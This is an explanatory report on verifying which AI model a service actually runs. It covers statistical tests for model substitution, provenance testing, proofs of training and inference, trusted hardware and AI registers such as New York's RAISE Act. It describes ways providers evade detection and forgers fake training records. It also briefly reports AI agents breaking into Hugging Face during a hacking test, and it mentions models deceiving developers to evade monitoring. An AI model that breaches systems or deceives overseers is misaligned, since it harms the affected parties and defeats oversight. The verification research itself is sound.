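A system prompt can change what a model calls itself. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. This made asking the models who they were a much less reliable way to identify them, although some occasionally contradicted the instruction. Without the instruction, the models usually gave their family name correctly, but they gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5 per cent of the time.

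A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can hash all of these files along with the weights. If it uses the model through an API, it normally can't see any of them and has to rely on what the provider says about them.

### When a service runs a different model

Providers have an incentive to substitute smaller or quantised models, which cost less to run. They may also redirect requests for operational reasons, such as when the servers for one version are overloaded. A customer who sees only the answers has to infer from them whether the provider switched models.

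Gao and colleagues treated this as a statistical problem. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two honest samples will differ. The test measures whether answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do:

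D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two from the service, and E means the average over many pairs. The function k gives the share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers match at 40 per cent of positions on average when both come from the trusted copy or both come from the service, but at only 38.5 per cent when one comes from each. D is then 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.385 = 0.03. To see whether this could be chance, a program can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times, recomputing D each time. If few shuffles give a D of 0.03 or more, the two sources probably differ.

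In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. It almost always detected answers from an entirely different model, but detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues tested commercial services in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. All four of Perplexity's failed. Its version of one small Llama model had a D of 0.03 from Meta's weights, about the same distance as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and states that the company did not see the results before publication. The findings are now mainly of historical interest because the providers have had more than two years to change their systems.

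A test of this kind works less well against a provider that tries to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues examined four ways of doing so:

- The provider can use a quantised version of the right model. Programs trained to tell its answers from the original's were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Similar programs had reached about 98 per cent when telling different models apart.
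- It can substitute only some of the answers. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, Gao's test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.
- It can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.
- It can withhold technical information that would help the customer.

On smaller models, Gao's test detected eight-bit quantisation less than 20 per cent of the time, even without any mixing. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median of 77.4 per cent, but their figure also covered more obvious changes, such as four-bit quantisation and watermarks.

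Benchmark scores are not much help either. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised version scored 77.8. Cai and colleagues also tried turning off random word choice and comparing answers directly. Across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Requiring an exact match would therefore wrongly flag honest providers.

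The best software method was to compare log probabilities, a measure of how likely the model is to produce each possible next token, because they reveal smaller changes than the text does. However, the customer needs a copy of the weights, which rules out proprietary models, and Anthropic, Mistral and several other providers did not return log probabilities in March 2025. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably detects substitution by a determined provider across all services. They were more hopeful about secure hardware that can attest to which model it is running, but only the provider can install it.

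Less sophisticated providers are easier to catch. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three shadow APIs with LLMmap, a program that sends models set questions and compares their answers with those of known models. Eleven appeared to be a different model from the one advertised. For example, one service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services' DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled a version that does not reason step by step before answering.

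To measure how often such a result is wrong, Zhang and colleagues set up six services of their own, three honest and three with substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service in 3 per cent of trials and missed a substitute in 5 per cent. Gao's test wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent and missed 18.7 per cent. If LLMmap's error rate was similar on the real services, 24 honest services would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain eleven. Even so, a resemblance does not prove which model was running or that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

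A customer might not notice the substitution of Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o-mini from ordinary use. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 44.6. But on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 14.4.

A correct model name doesn't guarantee the same results either. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three services, but the model got about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions right there, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. The shadow versions also appeared safer under one method for getting round safeguards, with a harmfulness score of about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the official model. A safety researcher who used a shadow API would have underestimated the risk from Google's model.

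Newer work covers partial substitution and other ways of giving customers less than they paid for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests services that pass requests on to other providers, using 16 models from ten families, and estimates the share of requests that go to a substitute. A provider could also run the recorded model but save money by limiting its reasoning. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) examines whether a service delivers the amount of reasoning that the customer bought.

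### Recovering lineage from the models themselves

Lineage on Hugging Face is mostly self-declared. A model's page can have a tag naming its parent, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees. The tree for one IBM model, Granite 3.1, spanned five generations and included 146 recorded descendants. A buyer of a model at the bottom of such a tree depends on every uploader in its line of descent having named the right parent. If one of them leaves out the tag, that uploader's model looks like a new base model, and the tags no longer link it or anything derived from it to the original.

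Licences also tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. For example, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tend to come before models under Apache 2.0 in a lineage, although Apache 2.0 has far fewer restrictions. A company that reads only the last model's page could therefore believe it has rights that the original developer never granted. Documentation tends to get shorter and rely more on templates, so the models with the longest histories may have the least information about them.

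Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other, but they measured resemblance from tags and model cards, so their finding cannot independently check the tags. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses the models' answers instead. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a fine-tuned model should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models.

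Suppose the hospital suspects that its vendor's model comes from a base model that the vendor did not name. A tester sends both models the same T random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to predict, and compares only the first token of each answer. The agreement rate is

μ = (number of prompts with the same first token) / T

Unrelated models agree on many prompts, so the agreement rate means little by itself. The tester also measures how often the vendor's model agrees with several control models that are not its parents. If the vendor's model agrees with the suspected parent on 610 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 420, the difference is about 8.5 standard errors, far more than chance would explain.

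The suspected parent has to beat every control by a statistically significant margin. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a lucky result, so Nikolić and colleagues use a standard correction that makes the threshold stricter. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5 per cent, the clearest difference must be significant at the 0.5 per cent level, and the threshold then loosens step by step to 5 per cent for the least clear one.

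Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections totalling more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found between 80 and 90 per cent of those that existed. This is accurate enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to support a lawsuit without other evidence, since up to one accusation in ten would be wrong. The largest models tested had four billion weights, a small fraction of Kimi K2's size. The researchers had also verified the true parents less thoroughly in the larger collection.

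The 5 per cent limit covers only errors from random sampling. Two medical models trained separately on similar data may agree often enough to look related. Poorly chosen controls cause both false matches and missed ones. If the suspected parent writes computer code and the controls are general chatbots, any other coding model may appear to derive from it. If one of the controls derives from the suspected parent, it may agree with the vendor's model almost as often as the parent does, and the test will miss a real relationship. Heavy fine-tuning can also erase the resemblance. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test and left deliberate disguise to later research, which is a serious limitation for a buyer who suspects a vendor of hiding a model's origin.

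Some models have several ancestors, because developers can merge the weights of two or more models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for a set of related models instead of a single parent. It repeatedly tests whether any remaining candidate is unusually similar to the model in question, removes those that are, and stops when none are left. The method is designed to return, with a chosen level of confidence, a set that includes every true relative among the candidates, but it cannot find an ancestor that was not included as a candidate.

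Similarity between two models also does not show which came first. Their rate of agreement is the same whichever is the parent, and two models derived from the same base model may be just as similar. To establish the order, an investigator needs evidence about dates, such as a hash of one model that an outside service timestamped before the other existed.

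## Proving that a recorded training run or test took place

A buyer can check some entries in a log without trusting whoever wrote them. If the hospital's vendor has logged a fine-tuning run, an outsider can repeat part of it and compare the results. If the vendor has logged a score of 94 per cent, it can supply a mathematical proof of the score, or run the test on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran. All of these methods take more work than writing a log entry, and some take much more.

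### Replaying parts of a training run

A training program adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and check whether it produces the weights the developer recorded.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model, and to check the work of outside computers that help with training. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps. It also records the examples used in each step, the settings and signatures of the data. A verifier loads the checkpoint W_t, trains for k steps to get W′_{t+k}, and accepts the record if

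d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) < δ

Here W_{t+k} is the developer's next checkpoint, d is the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets in advance. To save time, the verifier can repeat only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because a faked record is likely to contain sudden jumps.

Jia and colleagues argued that a forger with only the finished weights would have to invent a training history by working backwards from them, which takes at least as much computation as honest training. They tried several ways of faking a record, and none gave the forger an advantage.

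The tolerance is necessary because a replay rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip, the software and how much work the chip is handling at once. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

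Saving checkpoints more often leaves less time for these differences to build up, but it takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model the size of Kimi K2 takes two terabytes, and a thousand take two petabytes.

The verifier also needs to use the developer's weights and data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, points out that the verifier has to decrypt any encrypted checkpoints for the replay. It suggests leaving this to the trust's own staff or to third parties with a legal duty of secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a more private arrangement, in which the replay runs on a sealed computer cluster with no permanent storage or outside connection. The verifier receives only hashes of the checkpoints and data, but both sides have to trust the cluster.

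### How forgers exploited the tolerance

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented the first successful attack within months. The forger starts with the finished weights and invents a series of checkpoints leading up to them, each only slightly different from the next, then alters the training examples until a training step from any of these checkpoints hardly moves the weights. Suppose the verifier allows a replay to end up to 0.1 from the next checkpoint, the invented checkpoints are 0.01 apart, and a replay moves the weights by 0.001. The replay then ends at most 0.011 from the next checkpoint, so the verifier accepts the forged record.

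Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with a generous tolerance. The experiments had allowed the weights to differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps. When they reduced both the permitted difference and the number of steps about tenfold on the same set of images, the attack failed. A verifier could therefore defeat it by requiring frequent checkpoints.

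But Fang and colleagues' own attacks were more damaging to Proof-of-Learning, because they worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the resources of earlier ones. The team also found that because the verifier checks the largest updates, a forger can control which steps get checked, for example by including a few genuine steps with large updates and faking the rest. All seven researchers who had proposed Proof-of-Learning were on the team, so the finding is unlikely to rest on a misunderstanding of the method.

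Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of deep learning. Verifiers would need an accurate model of how rounding noise affects training so that they could set the tightest safe tolerance. They would also need a proof that knowing the final weights does not make a false history easier to construct. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack that exploits the lack of such a proof, but one may still exist.

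A replay can also succeed when the record names the wrong data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses "forgeability", the possibility of replacing the examples in a training record with others that produce almost the same updates. The hospital's vendor could in principle train on patient records it had no right to use, then search its licensed records for batches that would have changed the weights almost identically. A replay using those batches would stay within the tolerance.

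*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents methods for checking a developer's claims about the data used to train a model. In one, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, such as the order of the examples. This prevents a forger who works backwards from the finished weights from choosing whatever starting point and order make the fake easiest. Another method uses the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on a batch that the developer claims to have used shortly before, the claim is suspect. These checks caught every attack then known from the Proof-of-Learning literature, as well as others that the researchers devised. This evidence is experimental, so a new attack might still succeed.

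Cryptographers can prove that a training run took place without relying on a tolerance, but the proofs take too long to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an old and fairly small image classifier. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and a large language model would take far longer per step. To check claims about a large model's history, a buyer must therefore still rely on replays, signed records and the developer's word. Proofs about tests have advanced much further because a test runs the model without changing its weights.

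### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose somebody claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

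A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If even one number in C is wrong, a random r will almost certainly expose it, provided the other side settled on C before seeing r.

A full proof extends this kind of check to every operation in the model. The vendor first commits to the weights and intermediate results, so that it cannot adjust them to suit the random numbers. The hospital then checks the proof against these commitments and never needs the weights. For a test, the statement that the vendor proves is

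score(M, D) = s, where h(M) = a and h(D) = b

M is the model, D is the test set, s is the score, and a and b are the published hashes of M and D. The hospital sees s, a and b, but not M, and it doesn't need to see D.

A valid proof establishes the execution claim, that a model with hash a got this score on a test set with hash b. It establishes the model's identity only during the test, so the vendor would need further proofs to show that the model now answering the hospital also has hash a. It does not establish the model's history, whether the test is valid or whether the score is adequate. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

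Such a proof still offers more than a signed log entry. A vendor whose model scored 91 per cent on a test cannot produce a valid proof that it scored 94, even if its staff would sign a log entry saying so. If the proof fixes every random choice, the vendor also cannot get a higher score by re-running the test, because the same model always gets the same score. But the vendor could still fine-tune twenty versions of the model and publish a proof only for the best one.

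South and colleagues built a general system for such proofs. A program converts the model into a long list of equations, the developer runs the test normally, and the system produces a proof for each answer. The simplest option is for the developer to publish all the answers with their proofs, so that anyone can calculate the score. The developer can instead add a proof that combines the results and reveals only the score. This prevents competitors from using the answers to train a copycat model, but it also hides patterns in the errors. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition software that has good overall accuracy but much worse results for some groups. Similarly, a hospital that sees only "94 per cent" cannot tell whether most of the errors were in children's notes.

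A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model on them, so the procedure of Liang and colleagues has the developer commit to a model before the questions are chosen. The auditor first chooses the type of test and the range of acceptable results. The developer then commits to its model, the auditor chooses the questions, and the developer runs the model on them and proves the result. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it proves only how well the finished model does, not the training run.

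Normally, an outsider who wants to verify a test must either get the model's weights, which the company may have spent a fortune on, or trust the company to run the test honestly. A proof lets the company keep its weights private and gives the outsider a result it can check. The owner of a benchmark can also publish the hash of a secret test set, so that readers can later confirm, without seeing the questions, that two models were given the same test.

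However, a zero-knowledge proof hides information only from those who check the proof. The developer sees the test questions because it has to run its model on them, so an auditor will need new questions to test the next version fairly.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024 South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove that a language model with 250,000 weights had produced a single token. The prover also needed a 219-gigabyte file called the proving key. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. Such proofs typically take much more work to produce than to check, so almost all of the burden falls on the developer.

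Proofs have since become practical for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a model the provider had committed to. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of about 111 tokens a second for FlashProve on one graphics chip when it handles 24 requests together.

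The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system that produces proofs for longer replies from models with about 30 billion weights. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an older system, on a model with seven billion weights.

| System | Weights in the model | What was proved | Time to prove | Time to check | Reported by |
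|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | 250,000 | one token | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | South and colleagues |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | one run of the model | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 1.5 minutes | 19 seconds | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 3.7 minutes | 17 seconds per request | Razzaq |

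The tests used different hardware, which makes a large difference, and proved different amounts of work, so the table is better for showing the trend than for ranking the systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took almost nine minutes to prove the large version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on only 16 tokens, using 32 threads of an ordinary processor. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but that covers only the model's main operations.

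Proving every reply that a service sends would still take far longer than generating the replies. Solberg puts the proving time for Sable at 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. FlashProve also takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but the provider does this only once for roughly 16 million requests.

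A single benchmark, by contrast, would cost little to prove. Solberg estimates the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If each of the hospital's 500 patient notes, together with its summary, fits within that length, proving the whole test would cost about $32 and take one chip 13 hours. Checking all the proofs would take a few hours on one processor core. The total cost would be trivial compared with that of a clinical trial, or even of the staff time needed to write the benchmark.

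Sable's proofs reveal some information about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs, which is only forty tests of 500 notes each, would be enough to leak a private model. Sable therefore suits open models, or auditors whom the developer already trusts with some information.

FlashProve does hide the weights, but it accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, too few for many patient records. Solberg also points out that by default each proof covers only the model's most likely next token. This is enough for a multiple-choice test but not for a summary, which has hundreds of tokens. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but this option does not check the random choice of words, and it still accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. Neither system yet does everything the hospital would want for a private model that summarises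 long notes.

These limits may not last long. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they cannot directly prove what a graphics chip did with floating-point numbers. Sable converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers and has an exact rule for every rounding. Running this version twice gives identical results, which removes the noise that caused problems for Proof-of-Learning. But the proof covers the whole-number version, so it applies only if the provider serves that version.

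The two versions do not behave identically. Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model predicted the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Many of the differences are probably harmless, since several words may fit equally well. On two newer models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These losses are small, but a vendor should still sell the same version whose score it proved.

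A buyer of an open model can repeat the conversion and compare hashes, because Sable's conversion program always gives the same output for the same input. A buyer of a private model has to trust the vendor's claim that the integer version came from the advertised one, unless the vendor serves the integer version itself.

### Bugs and cheaper checks

The mathematics behind these proofs is sound as far as anyone knows, but programs that implement it can have bugs. In 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had designed an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common type of encryption. Two weeks later *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a valid-looking proof of an even better circuit. The company had exploited several flaws in Google's code to forge the proof and had not found such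 a circuit. Google fixed the flaws, and its scientific claims still stand, but until then its check could have accepted a false claim.

The arithmetic creates a subtler risk. To work quickly, Sable uses numbers that wrap around at about two billion, as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. On a clock, 3 and 15 are the same, so a poorly designed system could let a dishonest developer replace a correct value with a wrong one that wraps around to the same number. Solberg limits the values in every calculation so that none is large enough to wrap.

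FlashProve's developers stated its main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. They also wrote a second, slower program in Lean to verify FlashProve's proofs, and it gave the same results as the fast one on every test. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may still differ, and that Anthropic does not promise that they match. A hospital is unlikely to audit any of this itself, so it would rely on cryptographers who have.

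Customers who can accept weaker evidence have cheaper options. South and colleagues suggest that a provider should answer at once and prove the answer only if the customer challenges it. Suppose a provider secretly takes a fraction f of its answers from a cheaper model. If the customer challenges n answers at random, the probability of catching at least one substitute is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a provider substitutes a fifth of its answers, twenty challenges catch it about 99 per cent of the time. This is much better than Gao and colleagues' statistical test, which could hardly detect when a fifth of answers came from a quantised model. Challenges work only if the provider must keep the records needed to prove each answer and the customer treats a failure to produce a proof as a breach.

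*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that checks only some of the calculations used to produce a single answer. The provider commits to all the intermediate results with a Merkle tree, then reveals those along a selected path through the model. Committing took about six milliseconds and checking about twelve, compared with minutes of proving for zkLLM. However, the provider has to disclose the weights along the path, and the check can miss errors elsewhere.

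*Maverick* (2026) describes a method in which the customer's computer checks the provider's matrix multiplications as the answer arrives. It was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which is unrelated despite the shared name. That model's weights take up about 400 gigabytes, but the customer has to store only 3.3 gigabytes. The provider does no work beyond running the model, whereas FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt when it cannot share the work among several requests.

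### Chips that sign what they ran

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents are meant to stay secret even from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts the area's memory. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Outsiders can then check which program is running, and the program can attach its results to the signed hash.

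For an audit, the vendor and the auditor agree on a test program and inspect its code. The vendor supplies encrypted weights, the auditor supplies encrypted questions, and each side releases its decryption key only after receiving proof from the chip that it is running the agreed program. The program hashes the model and the test set, runs the test and reports the score. The result is again score(M, D) = s with both hashes, but this time neither side has seen the other's secrets, so the auditor can use the same questions again next year.

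*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes audits of this kind. Laminator, a system by Duddu and colleagues, applies a similar idea to model cards, using signed statements from the hardware to support claims about a model's training or accuracy. If a developer ran all of a model's training in protected hardware, such statements could also settle claims about the model's history, which zero-knowledge proofs cannot yet do for large models.

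Trusted hardware requires far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip just runs the model. The developer does not have to convert the model to integers, and rounding noise does not matter because nobody has to reproduce the result. The slowdown is usually modest on graphics chips that support protected execution, but a large model may run very slowly on hardware that supports it only on the main processor.

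Both sides still have to read the test program carefully, because a chip will sign an accurate statement even about a program that prints "94 per cent" whatever the model answers. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that they also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer designs the protection and vouches for the keys, and outsiders cannot easily inspect either.

In 2025 academic researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server could defeat the protection. They placed inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory, which let them observe or redirect the encrypted data. In one of these attacks, TEE.fail, they recovered keys that Intel's chips use to sign statements about what they are running. An attacker with such a key can sign a statement about a test that never took place. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to withstand such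 physical attacks.

That is a reasonable answer for a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about remote hackers. It is much less reassuring in an audit, where the vendor may own the servers and have a reason to cheat. The auditor can insist on using its own machines, but then it could use the same attack to copy the vendor's weights. A guarded data centre owned by neither would reduce both risks, as long as both trust the people who run it.

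## Registers and record-keeping required by law

The records described so far are mostly voluntary. If a vendor won't sign its models or prove its scores, a dissatisfied customer can only go elsewhere. A legislature can require developers to file information with a public authority, and punish those who omit something or lie. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to write true entries, and hashes and logs make those entries hard to change later.

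The legal effect of an entry varies. Registration means that the state knows a company or product exists and whom to contact about it, while approval means that an official has judged the product against some requirement and could have refused it. Many registers are compulsory but involve no approval. Operating without an entry is illegal, but the authority accepts any complete filing, so an entry in such a register shows only that the developer submitted the form.

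### Proposals for a national register

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that governments knew only what developers chose to disclose about their models. They proposed a register for models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, but would not hand over the weights or the data.

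This proposal would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. A hospital, for example, would have to ask its vendor for evidence of registration, so customers would do much of the enforcement. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description could lose its registration and therefore the right to sell the model.

Hadfield and colleagues presented registration as a first step that need not bring any other requirements. It would let officials identify who was responsible for a model, enforce existing laws such as export controls, and build expertise. If a government later wanted to license some uses, such as managing a power grid, it could build on the register. Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to expose companies that tried to avoid it. This is less convincing, because the register would not list those companies and somebody would have to find them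 by other means.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, developed the idea into a detailed design, with Hadfield as a co-author. Developers would register a model before deployment, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover:

- the developer, and whether the model is open source;
- the model's size, general architecture and functions;
- the hardware and computing power used to develop it;
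- the amount, type and provenance of the training data;
- the security measures that protect it;
- the developer's own evaluations and their results;
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

These fields mostly cover the model's history and test results, as the developer describes them. The recommended list omits a hash of the model's files, so an official who obtained a file could not tell from the entry whether it was the registered model. Adding one would take the developer almost no work.

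McKernon and colleagues wanted the register to help governments monitor the technology, enforce rules, develop new ones and build their own skills. They tried to limit the work by asking mainly for information that developers already have, and by letting developers group models into families and maintain full entries only for the most capable. They proposed no licensing or mandatory standards. Developers that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover.

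Much of the case for model registries rests on comparisons with other industries. Food facilities that supply the United States register their addresses and product categories with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a separate FDA database identifies medical devices by model and version. In the European Union, companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and submit safety data. Authorities evaluate the submissions, and substances of high concern need special authorisation. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens register who has access to the pathogens and how the laboratory secures them, and the government confirms this with inspections and background checks.

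The comparisons show that registration is common and workable, but they are weaker evidence that registration alone makes a product safer. In the chemical and pathogen examples, somebody examines what the registrant has filed. A chemical also stays the same after a company registers it, whereas an AI provider can change the model behind a name every week, and an entry updated twice a year would miss most of those changes.

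### New York's register of developers

New York has created part of such a register. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose revenues, including those of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of oversight costs. The state's Department of Financial Services opened a portal for the statements on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT, an office within the department, runs the portal.

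The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. It does not require model names, training histories or test results, so this is a register of developers. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but the Act does not let it reject a statement because it considers a model unsafe. DIGIT can add questions to the form, so later versions may ask about models.

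For now, the public and the state get information about the models themselves in other ways. Developers must publish a transparency report on their own websites with each new frontier model, giving its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

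Normally every three months, large developers also send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, explains that internal use matters because developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running an unreleased OpenAI model, which would not have appeared in a register that covered only models on the market.

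Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. DIGIT must review developers' reports.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, since it began during a test of hacking skills and led to no known injuries.

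Under the Act, DIGIT can impose a fine, after a hearing, of $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. The attorney general can sue large developers for failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking their own published safety frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

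These amounts are small for the companies concerned. A year of daily fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A fine of even 1 per cent of turnover, of the kind McKernon and colleagues proposed, would start at $5 million. The prospect of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

Enforcement also takes staff. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported DIGIT's first full-time appointment in September. EconoTimes reported that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still recruiting for it. Neither body is likely to check many filings in depth during the first year.

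### The European Union's database

The AI Act's database of high-risk systems lists products as well as their providers. It covers uses such as education, policing and managing workers. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires providers to enter the data and the Commission to run the database. Most entries will be public and machine-readable.

Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the list of required information. The provider must give its name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a brief description of how it works, and any certificate an outside body has issued for it. The provider must also give any other unambiguous reference that helps identify the system. A hash could serve this purpose, but the Act does not require one.

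Public authorities must register their use of listed systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* direct providers of systems for utilities such as water and electricity to national databases. People will therefore not be able to look up some of the systems that could affect them most.

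A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it falls within a listed area, must still register it. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept the duty. They were right to, because the authorities might otherwise never learn that a provider had exempted itself, and so could not question its reasons.

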